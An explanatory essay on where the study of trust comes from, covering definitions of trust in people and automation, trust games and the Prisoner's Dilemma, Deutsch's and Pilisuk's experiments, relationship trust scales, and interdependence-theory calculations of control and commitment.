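# Trust between people and artificial agents: its origins in social psychology and game theory

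## What it means to trust a partner whose choices affect you

Social scientists use the word "trust" to mean a person's willingness to depend on someone who could let them down. Psychologists were studying it in the laboratory by the 1950s, economists and management scholars took it up later, and from the 1970s engineers applied the word to automatic machinery. An ordinary case of trust between two people contains most of what the theories try to explain.

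A traveller in a railway station asks the man in the next seat to watch her suitcase while she buys a ticket. She is the trustor, the party who takes the risk, and he is the trustee, the party whose choice then decides the outcome. She could lose the suitcase, she does not know what he will do, and once she has joined the queue she can neither see him nor stop him from walking off with it. The word "trust" fits badly if any of these conditions is missing. If the suitcase is empty, she has nothing to lose, and if she stands over him, he has no real choice. Trust also requires another party to whom the trustor can be vulnerable. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because the weather is not such a party.

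### Definitions for people and for machines

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about supervisors and employees, gives the definition that most psychological work on trust in machines still starts from. It defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because she expects that party to do some particular thing that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control them. On this account trust itself carries no risk. A traveller could be willing to leave her suitcase with someone and never need to, and she takes a risk only if she leaves it and walks away.

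The definition covers only an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". Read literally, "perceives" means that the definition applies to a program whenever the trustor believes it acts of its own accord, whether or not it does. But the definition was written with people in mind, so its wording is probably not a strong basis for extending it to machines.

Mayer and colleagues also proposed that a trustee's trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. A man watching a woman's laptop must stay awake and notice a thief, but being good at this doesn't mean he could repair the laptop. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that he wants to do her good, apart from any profit to himself. Integrity is her perception that he keeps to principles she finds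 acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a man could consistently take whatever he can get away with. The three qualities can vary separately, so a kind man may still doze off. Mayer and colleagues suggest that integrity should matter more than benevolence when the trustee is a stranger, because the trustor has had little chance to learn how he feels about her.

Whether she leaves the case also depends on her general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most when the trustor knows nothing about the trustee. And she will act only if her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation. She may trust the man enough to leave a bag of laundry with him, but not a bag with her passport in it.

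In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the idea to technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an aircraft's autopilot. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. In the psychological framework they borrowed, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They chose "attitude" over "willingness" because a willingness is already an intention, and they wanted to keep trust separate from workload and an operator's confidence in her own skill. A pilot may trust the autopilot, mean to use it, and still fly by hand because she has no time to switch it on. For most purposes the two definitions agree, since both treat trust as a state of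 mind that comes before the act.

The qualities of the trustee needed more alteration. Lee and See replaced ability with performance, which is what the automation does and how reliably; integrity with process, which is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation; and benevolence with purpose, which is why its designers built it. The last substitution is the weakest, because a design purpose is not the same as goodwill towards the user. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but answer that it embodies those of its designers. One questionnaire built on this scheme asks, under "purpose", only whether the system's programmers made it for the task at hand (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*), so a system built for a bad end could pass.

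### Trust, trusting behaviour, reliance and cooperation

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things that do not always occur together. Suppose the traveller thinks the man beside her looks shifty and would rather not leave him anything. But her train goes in ten minutes, she cannot get her case through the crowd, and a security camera points at the seats. So she asks him to watch the case, he agrees, and she goes. He is in fact honest, and the case is still there when she comes back.

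The man's trustworthiness, meaning the qualities that would make trust in him well placed, was high throughout. But the woman judged those qualities to be poor, so his perceived trustworthiness was low, and so was her trust. She still showed trusting behaviour, because she took the risk, whatever her attitude. A researcher who watched only her actions would have called her a trusting person.

She relied on the camera. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will work as expected, with no belief about its goodwill. People can rely on one another in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on the colleague without trusting him, since he never committed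 to feeding anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust presents the philosopher Annette Baier's view that people who merely rely on someone are disappointed when that person fails them, whereas people who trust someone can be betrayed.

The traveller and the man also cooperated, since each did their part, but she trusted him very little. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but works smoothly with him because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Cooperation is poor evidence of trust when somebody else's threat removes most of the vulnerability.

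Because of these gaps, a questionnaire and a game played for money can disagree without either being wrong. The questionnaire measures perceived trustworthiness or trust, usually both at once, while the game measures trusting behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and others who call a system untrustworthy but follow its advice anyway.

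### Two games and how to read them

Researchers mostly use games to observe trusting behaviour under controlled conditions. A game in this sense is a full description of who may do what, in what order, and what each player then receives. It captures interdependence, meaning that each party's outcome depends on the other's choice as well as its own.

A payoff matrix sets out a two-player game as a grid. One player chooses a row and the other a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where the choices meet shows what each player gets, with the row player's payoff first. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs in dollars:

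| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| **Row defects** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 20 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and so does Column, because the grid is symmetric. So two players who each follow their own interest get 10 apiece when they could have had 20. Only the order of the payoffs matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes as T > R > P > S. T goes to a player who defects alone, R to each of two cooperators, P to each of two defectors, and S to a player who cooperates alone.

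Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects who must each confess or keep silent, to make the idea accessible to psychologists at Stanford.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an imperfect model of the suitcase example because both players move at once and either can exploit the other. A player may defect because she is afraid of ending up with nothing or because she hopes to get the 40, and her choice does not show which. The traveller at the station does not have the second motive, because she cannot take anything from the man by keeping her suitcase.

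In a trust game, the first player (the trustor) may hand over something of value, and the second (the trustee) then decides whether to repay it. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, list four features of these situations, which they take from the sociologist James Coleman. The trustor chooses freely. Time passes between her choice and the trustee's. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if she has shown some. If he abuses it fully, she ends up worse off than if she had never trusted him.

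The version that most experimenters use comes from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, and first went by the name of the investment game. Two players who do not know each other start with $10 each. The trustor sends any part of her $10, including none of it. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee, who knows how much she sent, may return any part of the tripled sum or keep it all, and the game ends there. If the trustor sends *s* and the trustee returns *r*, then:

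- the trustor finishes with 10 − *s* + *r*
- the trustee finishes with 10 + 3*s* − *r*

If she sends 4, she has 6 left and he has 22. If he then returns 6, she finishes with 12 and he with 16, and both have gained. The strangers play only once so that reputation, contracts and threats of punishment cannot explain what they do.

A simpler form of this game restricts each player to two options. The trustor sends all of her $10 or none. If she sends it, the trustee holds $40, and he either returns 20 or keeps everything:

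| | Trustee honours trust | Trustee betrays trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor declines** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Trustor trusts** | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |

The top row shows the same payoffs twice because the trustee has nothing to decide if the trustor declines to trust him. The grid does not show that he chooses only after seeing what she has done. The four sums are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but the trustor's best result is now 20, which she gets only if she trusts and he honours that trust.

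The payoffs satisfy the conditions that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi set for a two-option trust game. The trustor prefers honoured trust to no trust, and no trust to betrayal (20, 10, 0). The trustee gets most by betraying her, but he still does better by honouring her trust than he would if she declined (40, 20, 10). The extra 20 he gets from betrayal is the temptation. Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player maximises its own payoff. It therefore predicts that she will decline and both will stay at 10.

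Once she sends the money, the pair's total rises from 20 to 40, and his choice affects only how they divide it. In an earlier trust game by the economist David Kreps, the second player's choice also changes the total. Both players get nothing if the first declines to trust. If she does trust, they get 10 each when the second honours that trust, but she loses 5 and he gains 15 when he betrays it. Betrayal therefore reduces the total from 20 to 10. A trustee who cared only about the total would honour trust in Kreps's game but would have no reason to prefer either option in the game above.

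### Artificial agents as partners

An artificial agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions. A one-line script that returns 20 whenever it receives 30 is an artificial agent, and so is an assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to converse and carry out tasks. A suitcase padlock is not, because it chooses nothing. An agent need not be intelligent, so the term is broader in one respect than "artificial intelligence", which Everett and colleagues use for systems that do work usually requiring human intelligence.

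An artificial agent can take either role in the trust game under the same rules and with the same sums. A person who betrays trust leaves with $40 to spend, but Everett and colleagues caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. When a program is the trustee, the temptation to betray that makes the game a test of trust may therefore be missing, or may belong to whoever runs the program.

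Social psychologists have treated trust as an expectation about a partner, and game theorists have treated it as a bet on the partner's incentives. Later experimenters attributed it partly to social norms and emotion. Researchers disagree about whether any of these accounts applies to artificial agents. Some hold that people judge and treat machines much as they do other people, while several philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it.

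## Trust as an expectation about a partner: the first experiments and the study of close relationships

Social psychologists first studied trust as one person's expectation about another. On this view, the traveller at the station trusts the man beside her if she expects him to guard her suitcase, knows she will suffer if he does not, and acts on her expectation anyway. Her expectation may be wrong, and it may change as she learns more. Psychologists could therefore ask where such expectations come from and whether people act on them.

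### Deutsch's experiment

Morton Deutsch, an American social psychologist, began studying trust in the laboratory in the 1950s. He had flown thirty bombing missions against Germany, and he began his doctoral research on cooperation and competition because he was concerned about nuclear war. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology* (1999), Deutsch recalled that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa later introduced him to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the experiments.

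The results appeared in Deutsch (1958), *Trust and suspicion*. At the time, people discussing the arms race often spoke of trust and betrayal, but psychologists had written little about either. Deutsch did not find the word "trust" in the indexes of half a dozen or more leading social psychology textbooks. As far as he knew, nobody had studied it experimentally before.

Deutsch held that a person trusts that an event will happen if she expects it and her expectation leads her to do something that she believes will hurt her more if she is wrong than it will benefit her if she is right. The traveller fits this definition, because losing her passport and clothes would be much worse than having to drag her case to the ticket office. Someone who buys a lottery ticket does not, since he risks a dollar to win thousands. A person with more to lose than to gain has good reason to go ahead only if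 she thinks the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, so trust in his sense requires some confidence.

The definition is too broad because it covers any event, so a farmer who counts on rain would be trusting the weather. Deutsch's 1962 wording, which the reference site Open Measure reproduces, fixes this by making the outcome depend on another person's behaviour. It also uses the term "trusting choice" for taking the risk. Mayer and colleagues later separated the willingness to take a risk from the act itself, but for Deutsch the expectation counted as trust only when it led to behaviour.

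In Deutsch's main experiment, students played the Prisoner's Dilemma under one of three sets of instructions. He asked the first group to care about the other player's welfare as much as their own (a cooperative orientation), the second to care only about their own winnings (individualistic), and the third to win as much as they could and more than the other player (competitive). He predicted that cooperative players would trust one another, that competitive players would not, and that individualistic players would trust only if they knew something about how the other person was going to play.

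*Trust*, a textbook chapter by Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, reports that 89% of players cooperated when given cooperative instructions and 12.5% when given competitive ones. The payoffs were the same for everyone, so a few sentences of instruction had produced the difference. Players given individualistic instructions fell in between, and more of them cooperated when they could exchange notes before choosing.

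It is less clear what the instructions changed. As Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out, Deutsch told players which orientation to adopt but reported no check that they had adopted it. A student told to care about his partner may have come to care about her and to expect the same in return, or he may simply have done what he thought the experimenter wanted.

Later experiments support the view that such instructions at least change how people play. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) used a game in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, and continuing slightly lowers the player's own payoff while raising the partner's by more. Players given no instructions about their motives behaved much like players primed to compete, and differently from those primed to be individualistic. An uninstructed group is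 therefore not a neutral baseline, and researchers may be wrong to assume that its members only want the most money for themselves.

Deutsch went on to vary other conditions, such as communication, threats and differences in power. He summed up the pattern in his "crude law of social relations", which holds that the typical effects of cooperation also tend to cause it. For instance, working together produces friendly attitudes and open communication, which in turn make people more likely to cooperate. Suspicion and threats likewise tend to both result from competition and encourage it. Deutsch wrote that Prisoner's Dilemma experiments were so easy to run that a "torrent" of studies followed, most of them of no theoretical significance.

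### A disarmament game

The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of an arms race, because a government can usually disarm by degrees. In 1965 Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, described a version that allowed for this. They paired 128 male college students who did not know each other and kept the members of each pair out of sight and hearing of one another. Each player had a board with twenty tokens, all white side up, and could turn any number of them over to blue. Every token he turned cost him one unit and gave his partner two. If player A turns *a* tokens and player B turns *b*, then:

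- A receives 2*b* − *a*
- B receives 2*a* − *b*

Each player receives 20 units if both turn all twenty, and nothing if neither turns any. A player who turns all twenty while his partner turns none loses 20, and the partner gains 40. Each unit was worth a fifth of a cent, so two players who cooperated fully in all 55 games would have earned $2.20 each.

Half of the pairs played with plain poker chips. For the other half, the white side of each token showed a missile and the blue side a factory, and the board represented a country. The change in tokens and board made no difference to how the pairs ended up. Pilisuk and colleagues classified the pairs by their last five games. In 26 pairs, the "Doves", both players were turning nearly all their tokens, and in 17, the "Hawks", both were turning hardly any. The other 21, the "Mugwumps", had settled into neither pattern.

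The students' personalities explained little of this. Pilisuk and colleagues measured five traits, including the students' political internationalism. Only tolerance of ambiguity was clearly related to the outcome, when both members of a pair scored high on it. One student who actively supported disarmament in real life kept rearming at his partner's expense. He said afterwards that he had felt he ought to disarm, but the chance to make a killing was too good.

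Play early in the session was more informative. In the first five games, the average player in a future Dove pair turned 8.5 tokens, and the average future Hawk turned 4.8. Even the less generous member of each Dove pair turned 6.6 on average, compared with 5.6 for the more generous member of each Hawk pair. Two players seldom made a large cooperative move in the same game, so one usually had to go first. But a player whose partner did not respond soon gave up. Future Hawks made a few one-sided offers at the start and then almost none.

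These results fit the idea that trust is an expectation people form from a partner's behaviour, but they do not establish it. Nobody assigned the pairs to start generously or meanly, so their early moves may have reflected some difference between the players that the five traits did not cover. Pilisuk and colleagues acknowledged that a firmer test would need partners who followed a script.

Pilisuk and colleagues did find one cause by experiment. Pairs became Doves more often if they started with a slow version of the game, in which each player made twenty small moves and could turn at most two tokens at a time. The payoffs were the same as in the quick version, and neither player learned what the other had done until the end. The researchers suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the situation, but they could not rule out that students turned more tokens because they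 were bored and had twenty chances to do so.

The game has obvious limits as a model of rivalry between states. The students who played it could lose only a few cents and answered to nobody. The story about missiles and factories also had no effect, which suggests that the players were responding to the payoffs and to each other and paid little attention to it.

### From strangers to partners

Players in these experiments knew almost nothing about each other, so they had to base their expectations on the instructions, the moves, or their beliefs about people in general. In 1967 the American psychologist Julian Rotter published the Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire to measure those general beliefs. He treated trust as a generalised expectancy that one can rely on what other people say, including their promises. Someone who scores high tends to believe a salesman, a politician and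 a new neighbour. Rotter compared the scores of students in fraternities and sororities with how trusting they seemed to housemates who had lived with them for some time, and the two agreed fairly well.

A general expectancy is useful mainly when a person has no other information. A woman may think that most people are selfish and still trust her husband completely. Robert Larzelere and Ted Huston therefore published a separate questionnaire in 1980, the Dyadic Trust Scale, which asks about one partner's honesty and benevolence. They gave it to people who were dating, married or divorced. Trust in a partner was distinct from trust in people generally, and it correlated with love and with how much people confided in the partner.

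In 1985, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith. If a man has come home by six every evening for a year, his wife expects him by six tonight. This is predictability, an expectation based on his past behavior. She may also conclude that he is a reliable person, especially if he has kept his word when it would have been easy to break it. This is dependability, a belief about his character. Faith goes beyond the evidence, as when she believes he would look after her through a long illness although they have never faced anything like it.

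Rempel and colleagues expected three components of trust to develop as a relationship matures, roughly in the order of predictability, dependability and faith. They surveyed established couples and found that the three were distinct, and that faith was the most closely related to love and happiness. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show that the three develop in sequence. It also cannot show that faith makes people happy, since happy people may find it easier to have faith. The scheme has still been influential, and the researcher Bonnie Muir soon applied it to machines.

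Daniel McAllister drew a related distinction in 1995 for people who work together. As Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa summarise it, people can come to trust someone cognitively, for reasons such as competence and reliability, or affectively, through an emotional bond. An accountant may trust one colleague's figures because they have always been right, and trust another with news of her divorce because they are fond of each other. The two kinds of trust are connected, and a long working relationship usually involves both.

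All these questionnaires record what people say about themselves and others. Glaeser, Laibson, Scheinkman and Soutter (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, checked such answers against behaviour by combining a survey with two experiments. Standard survey questions about trusting other people predicted how trustworthy the respondents were much better than they predicted how much the respondents trusted. Questions about times when respondents had taken a risk on someone in the past were better predictors of who would do so in the experiments. Perhaps people judge human nature partly by their own, so honest people are more likely to say that most people are honest.

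### Does trust predict cooperation?

If trust is an expectation that guides behaviour, people who expect cooperation should cooperate more, especially when the partner has a strong reason not to cooperate. When two people's interests coincide, each can expect the other to cooperate out of self-interest. The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls this expectation "assurance" and reserves "trust" for the belief that someone means well. A bicycle shop in Amsterdam that makes its customers leave something valuable behind has assurance, so it can hire out bicycles to people it does not trust.

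In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) tested both predictions by pooling 212 results from studies of social dilemmas, games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and its versions for larger groups. In some studies, researchers asked players what they thought their partners would do. In others, they measured general trust with questionnaires such as Rotter's. Balliet and Van Lange expressed each result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

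Players' expectations about their partners correlated with their own cooperation at *r* = .58, a strong relation by the standards of psychology, while general trust correlated with cooperation at *r* = .26. Expectations therefore accounted for about 34% of the variation in cooperation and general trust for about 7%, the squares of the two correlations. What a player expects of this partner in this game is far more closely related to her cooperation than what she thinks of people in general, as Larzelere and Huston would have predicted.

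To measure how far interests conflict, Balliet and Van Lange used an index that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, one of Pilisuk's co-authors, had proposed in 1967. With R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, the index is:

(R − P) / (T − S)

A low index means a sharp conflict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 20, mutual defection 10, defecting alone 40 and cooperating alone 0, the index is 10/40, or .25. If the corresponding payoffs are 9, −9, 10 and −10, the index is 18/20, or .90, and a player gains only 1 by exploiting a cooperator. The index combines several features of a game in one number, whereas interdependence theorists prefer to measure separately how much each player controls the other's outcomes.

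Expectations predicted cooperation better in games with more conflict. The average correlation was .65 in 31 results from games with an index of .33, and .45 in 18 results from games with an index of .50. The pattern remained after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for other differences between the studies, such as group size, payment and year. They found no reliable effect of conflict for general trust alone, but they had only 25 results to test this.

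Deutsch's studies from 1960 had an index of .90, so they offered players very little temptation. Balliet and Van Lange list three correlations between expectation and cooperation from these studies, of .74, .45 and .24, each based on fewer than forty people. With samples that small, the spread could easily be due to chance. Deutsch's experiments began this line of research, but they used a game in which, on the later evidence, trust should matter least.

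Most of the evidence about conflict comes from comparing different studies, which may differ in unrecorded ways. A few researchers varied the conflict within a single study, and their results are consistent with that evidence. Parks and Hulbert (1995) found that people high in general trust cooperated more than people low in trust when they stood to lose a lot if their partner defected, but not when they stood to lose little. Shallcross and Simpson (2012) watched couples discuss sacrifices that one partner wanted from the other. Highly trusting people were more accommodating about major sacrifices than minor ones, while people low in trust were less accommodating about major sacrifices than minor ones.

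Two other results from the meta-analysis are harder to explain. The correlation between expectation and cooperation was .58 whether people played once or repeatedly, although trust might seem to matter more at the start of a relationship that could last. The correlation was also weaker between groups (.43) than between individuals (.60). Groups sometimes exploit another group because they expect it to cooperate.

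### Kindness or trust?

Deutsch inferred trust from a cooperative choice, but a player may cooperate because she wants the other person to do well, whatever she expects of him. Pulford and colleagues define several motives by what a player tries to maximise: her own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, her lead over the partner, or equality. Applying these to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 20, 10, 40 and 0 shows when an expectation can make a difference. In each cell, the first number is what cooperating is worth to her and the second is what defecting is worth:

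| What she wants | If he cooperates | If he defects | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most for herself | 20 or 40 | 0 or 10 | Defect |
| The largest total | 40 or 40 | 40 or 20 | Cooperate |
| The largest lead | 0 or 40 | −40 or 0 | Defect |
| The smallest gap | 0 or −40 | −40 or 0 | Do what he does |

Only a player who wants equality needs to predict what her partner will do. Someone who wants the largest total never does worse by cooperating, even if she is sure that her partner will defect. Deutsch gave his cooperative group a motive very close to this one when he told them to count the other person's welfare as equal to their own. A student who followed those instructions exactly did not need trust, so the 89% cannot be read as the share who trusted their partners. The competitive players did not need trust either, because they would have defected even on a partner they knew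 to be honest.

The meta-analysis does not by itself show that expecting a partner to cooperate causes people to cooperate. Kind people may cooperate out of kindness and also assume that others are as kind as they are, which would produce a correlation between expectation and cooperation even if neither caused the other. People may also choose first and justify the choice afterwards. A player who has just defected can feel better about it by deciding that her partner was going to defect too.

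Balliet and Van Lange considered both explanations. If players were making excuses for their choices, the correlation should be higher in studies that asked about expectations after the choice. It was .55 in those studies and .58 in studies that asked beforehand, so excuses probably explain little. This result does not rule out the first explanation, because a kind person can assume that others are kind before she chooses. But Balliet and Van Lange point out that people's social motives correlate with their expectations at only .32, which seems too weak to account for all of the .58 correlation.

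Experiments that changed players' expectations directly, such as those of Liebrand and colleagues (1986) and Lanzetta and Englis (1989), provide more persuasive evidence. Players who came to expect more cooperation cooperated more themselves. Unconditional kindness cannot explain this result, but it is consistent with many players being willing to cooperate as long as they are not the only one. Whether those players cooperate depends on their trust in their partner.

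Balliet and Van Lange left trust games out of their analysis because the two players have different roles and move in turn. The same objection applies to trust games, however, since a trustor who sends $5 to a stranger may simply be giving it away. *Trust Game Experiment*, a teaching module in the online handbook EconPort, describes a way to separate the motives. Some people play the trust game and others play a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no move. A person who sends money in the dictator game cannot be hoping to get any of it back. If people send an average of $5 in the trust game and $2 in the dictator game, about $3 of the transfer depends on what they expect the trustee to do.

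## Interdependence theory: measuring who controls whose outcomes

A person's expectations of a partner matter only if the partner's choice can change her result. The American social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley built interdependence theory around this kind of dependence in two books, *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). The theory describes a situation by how much each party controls its own outcomes, how much it controls the other party's, and how much outcomes depend on both choices together. An outcome can be money, pleasure, embarrassment or a clean kitchen.

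### Three kinds of control

In the two-option trust game, let A stand for the trustor's payoff, with two indices. The first is her choice (1 for trusting, 2 for declining) and the second is the trustee's (1 for honouring trust, 2 for betraying it). Then A11 = 20, A12 = 0, and A21 and A22 are both 10. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, a paper that applies the theory to robots, write the three kinds of control in this form:

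- Own control = 0.5[(A11 + A12) − (A21 + A22)] = 0.5[20 − 20] = 0
- Partner control = 0.5[(A11 + A21) − (A12 + A22)] = 0.5[30 − 10] = 10
- Joint control = 0.5[(A11 + A22) − (A12 + A21)] = 0.5[30 − 10] = 10

Kelley and Thibaut's own names for them were reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control.

Each formula compares two averages. Own control is the trustor's average payoff from trusting minus her average payoff from declining, weighting the trustee's two choices equally. Both averages are 10, so she cannot raise her average payoff alone. Partner control is the difference the trustee's choice makes to her average payoff, which is 15 when he is honest and 5 when he is not. Joint control measures how far her best choice depends on his. Compared with declining, trusting gains her 10 if he honours her trust and loses her 10 if he betrays it.

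"Control" here means only the average effect of a choice, so a trustor with no own control can still guarantee herself 10 by declining. The averages also don't show that the trustee's power depends on her choice. His choice changes her outcome by 20 if she trusts him and has no effect if she doesn't, which is why partner control and joint control are equal in this game.

The same calculation for the trustee, whose payoffs are 20, 40, 10 and 10, gives own control of −10, because he gets 10 more on average by betraying. The trustor's decision to trust raises his payoff by 20 on average, so she has more power over his result than he has over hers, but she has already used that power by the time he chooses.

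Kelley and Thibaut also combined the controls into an index of correspondence, which is 1 when two people's interests coincide and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, gives the formula. With O, P and J for own, partner and joint control, and A and B for the two people, it is:

2(O_A P_B + P_A O_B + J_A J_B) / (the sum of the squares of all six controls)

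The trust game scores −.50, and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four payoffs scores −.83. Conflict is milder in the trust game, as expected when only one player can exploit the other.

### How people transform the payoffs

A trustee who considered only his own payoffs would keep the $40. To explain why many people don't, Kelley and Thibaut distinguished the given payoffs, which reflect a person's immediate self-interest, from the effective payoffs, which guide the person's choice. They called the change from given to effective payoffs the transformation of motivation.

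Suppose the trustee counts each of the trustor's dollars as worth *w* of his own. Honouring her trust is then worth 20 + 20*w* to him, and betraying it is worth 40. He honours it only if *w* is greater than 1, which means caring more about her money than about his own. In Kreps's trust game, where betrayal reduces the total, honouring her trust is worth 10 + 10*w* to him and betraying it is worth 15 − 5*w*. He honours it if *w* is greater than one third, so he can care less about her money than about his own and still honour her trust.

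A trustee who wants equal shares returns the $20 even if he doesn't care about the trustor's welfare, because each then has $20. He may also return it for the sake of future games. If he expects her to decline every later game once he has betrayed her, betrayal loses him $10 in each one, which cancels his $20 gain after two games.

Borden illustrates the same idea with Kelley's example of a couple whose flat needs cleaning. The man rates the outcome at 3 if both clean, −6 if he cleans alone, 8 if she cleans alone and −1 if nobody does. His control over his own outcomes is −5 because he dislikes cleaning, and his partner's control over them is 9 because he very much likes her to do it. The woman would rather clean than not, and would like him to clean too. Their index of correspondence is only .16.

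Then each considers the other's feelings. He minds cleaning less when he thinks about how much it would please her, and both remember that they enjoy doing things together. His own control rises from −5 to −2, his joint control from 0 to 4, and the couple's index to .61. They could also have settled the matter by taking turns, or he could have announced that he was starting on the bathroom and left her to respond.

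People can also transform the payoffs competitively, by caring about their lead over the other player, as Deutsch's competitive group was instructed to do. Transformation doesn't always take much thought. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) suggest in *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships* that couples who repeatedly face the same dilemma develop habits for dealing with it.

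### What a sacrifice reveals

If people act on transformed payoffs, a partner can learn about their motives by comparing what they did with what would have earned them the most. Suppose half of trustees care enough about fairness to return the $20 and the other half care only about money. When betrayal pays $40, only the fair ones return anything, so a trustor who gets her $20 back knows which kind she has met. If a $25 fine reduces the payoff from betrayal to $15, everyone returns the $20, and the trustor still has only an even chance of guessing which kind she has met.

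Wieselquist and colleagues argue that trust within couples rests on seeing a partner act against their own immediate inclinations. If a husband snaps at his wife and she answers kindly despite an impulse to snap back, he has some evidence that she cares about him. She learns nothing about his feelings for her when he goes to a party he was looking forward to anyway. They define trust as a person's gauge of how committed the partner is. They describe a cycle in which a person who depends on a relationship becomes committed to it and makes sacrifices for it. The partner notices, trusts more, and becomes willing to depend on the relationship in turn.

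They tested the model on 53 dating couples over about ten weeks and on 65 married couples over about a year. For one measure, people named the four most important activities in their lives apart from the relationship, then said how far they would consider giving up each one to keep the relationship. The results fitted the cycle, both at single points in time and in changes between them. But the sacrifices were hypothetical, and the data came from questionnaires. The couples who stayed in the study were also a select group, since thirteen of the dating couples broke up before the end and the married sample had begun with 123 couples.

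A sacrifice is also less informative when it serves the giver's longer-term interest. Wieselquist and colleagues acknowledge that committed people may be generous partly to encourage their partner to reciprocate. Powell and Van Vugt, in *Genuine Giving or Selfish Sacrifice* (2003), add that the amount given up matters most to people with little commitment, and that in some circumstances less committed people sacrifice more. A wife should probably not conclude much from her husband giving up one evening's football.

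### Alternatives and commitment

Thibaut and Kelley thought that people judge a relationship against two standards. The comparison level is what a person has come to expect from relationships in general, and the comparison level for alternatives is the best she could get outside this one. As *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010) summarises the theory, the comparison level determines satisfaction, while alternatives affect commitment. A woman whose earlier partners were kinder may be unhappy with her husband but stay with him because she could not afford to live alone.

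In the trust game, a better alternative gives the trustor less reason to trust but does not change how much the trustee can affect her payoff if she does. If somebody else offers her a guaranteed $14, declining to trust is worth $14 instead of $10. Her own control falls from 0 to −4, while partner control and joint control stay at 10.

Caryl Rusbult, an American psychologist who had attended a seminar of Thibaut's, turned this idea into a model of commitment. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) traces the model to a drive across the United States in 1976, when a travelling companion asked Rusbult why people stick with their partners. She described research on attraction at length, but her companion then asked the question again.

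Rusbult proposed that commitment depends on satisfaction, the quality of the alternatives, and investments, which are whatever a person would lose if the relationship ended, such as shared friends, a house or years of effort. Rusbult and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Le and Agnew of 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Commitment correlated with satisfaction at .68, with the quality of alternatives at −.48 and with investments at .46, and the three together accounted for 61% of its variation. In the 12 studies that followed people over time, commitment correlated at .47 with whether they later stayed.

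Satisfaction was the best predictor of the three, but the other two factors matter most where satisfaction predicts wrongly. In a study of women at a shelter for victims of domestic violence, Rusbult and Martz (1995) found that poor alternatives and large investments were strongly related to whether the women went back to their partners. Satisfaction was related weakly or not at all, depending on how they measured it. A woman may be committed to a man in Rusbult's sense and have every reason not to trust him, so her commitment is evidence of trust only if she could realistically leave.

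### Gottman's trust index

John Gottman, an American psychologist known for observing couples in a laboratory, tried to calculate trust itself from payoffs. His original index allowed each partner three possible actions. Razin and Feigh's version for two actions is:

Trust index = 0.5 + own control / (2 × partner control)

In the trust game, the index is 0.5 + 0/20, or .50. With the outside offer of $14, it drops to 0.5 − 4/20, or .30. Razin and Feigh interpret values above .50 as trust the trustor gives freely, and values below .50 as trust the partner has to induce, because the trustor would otherwise prefer not to take part.

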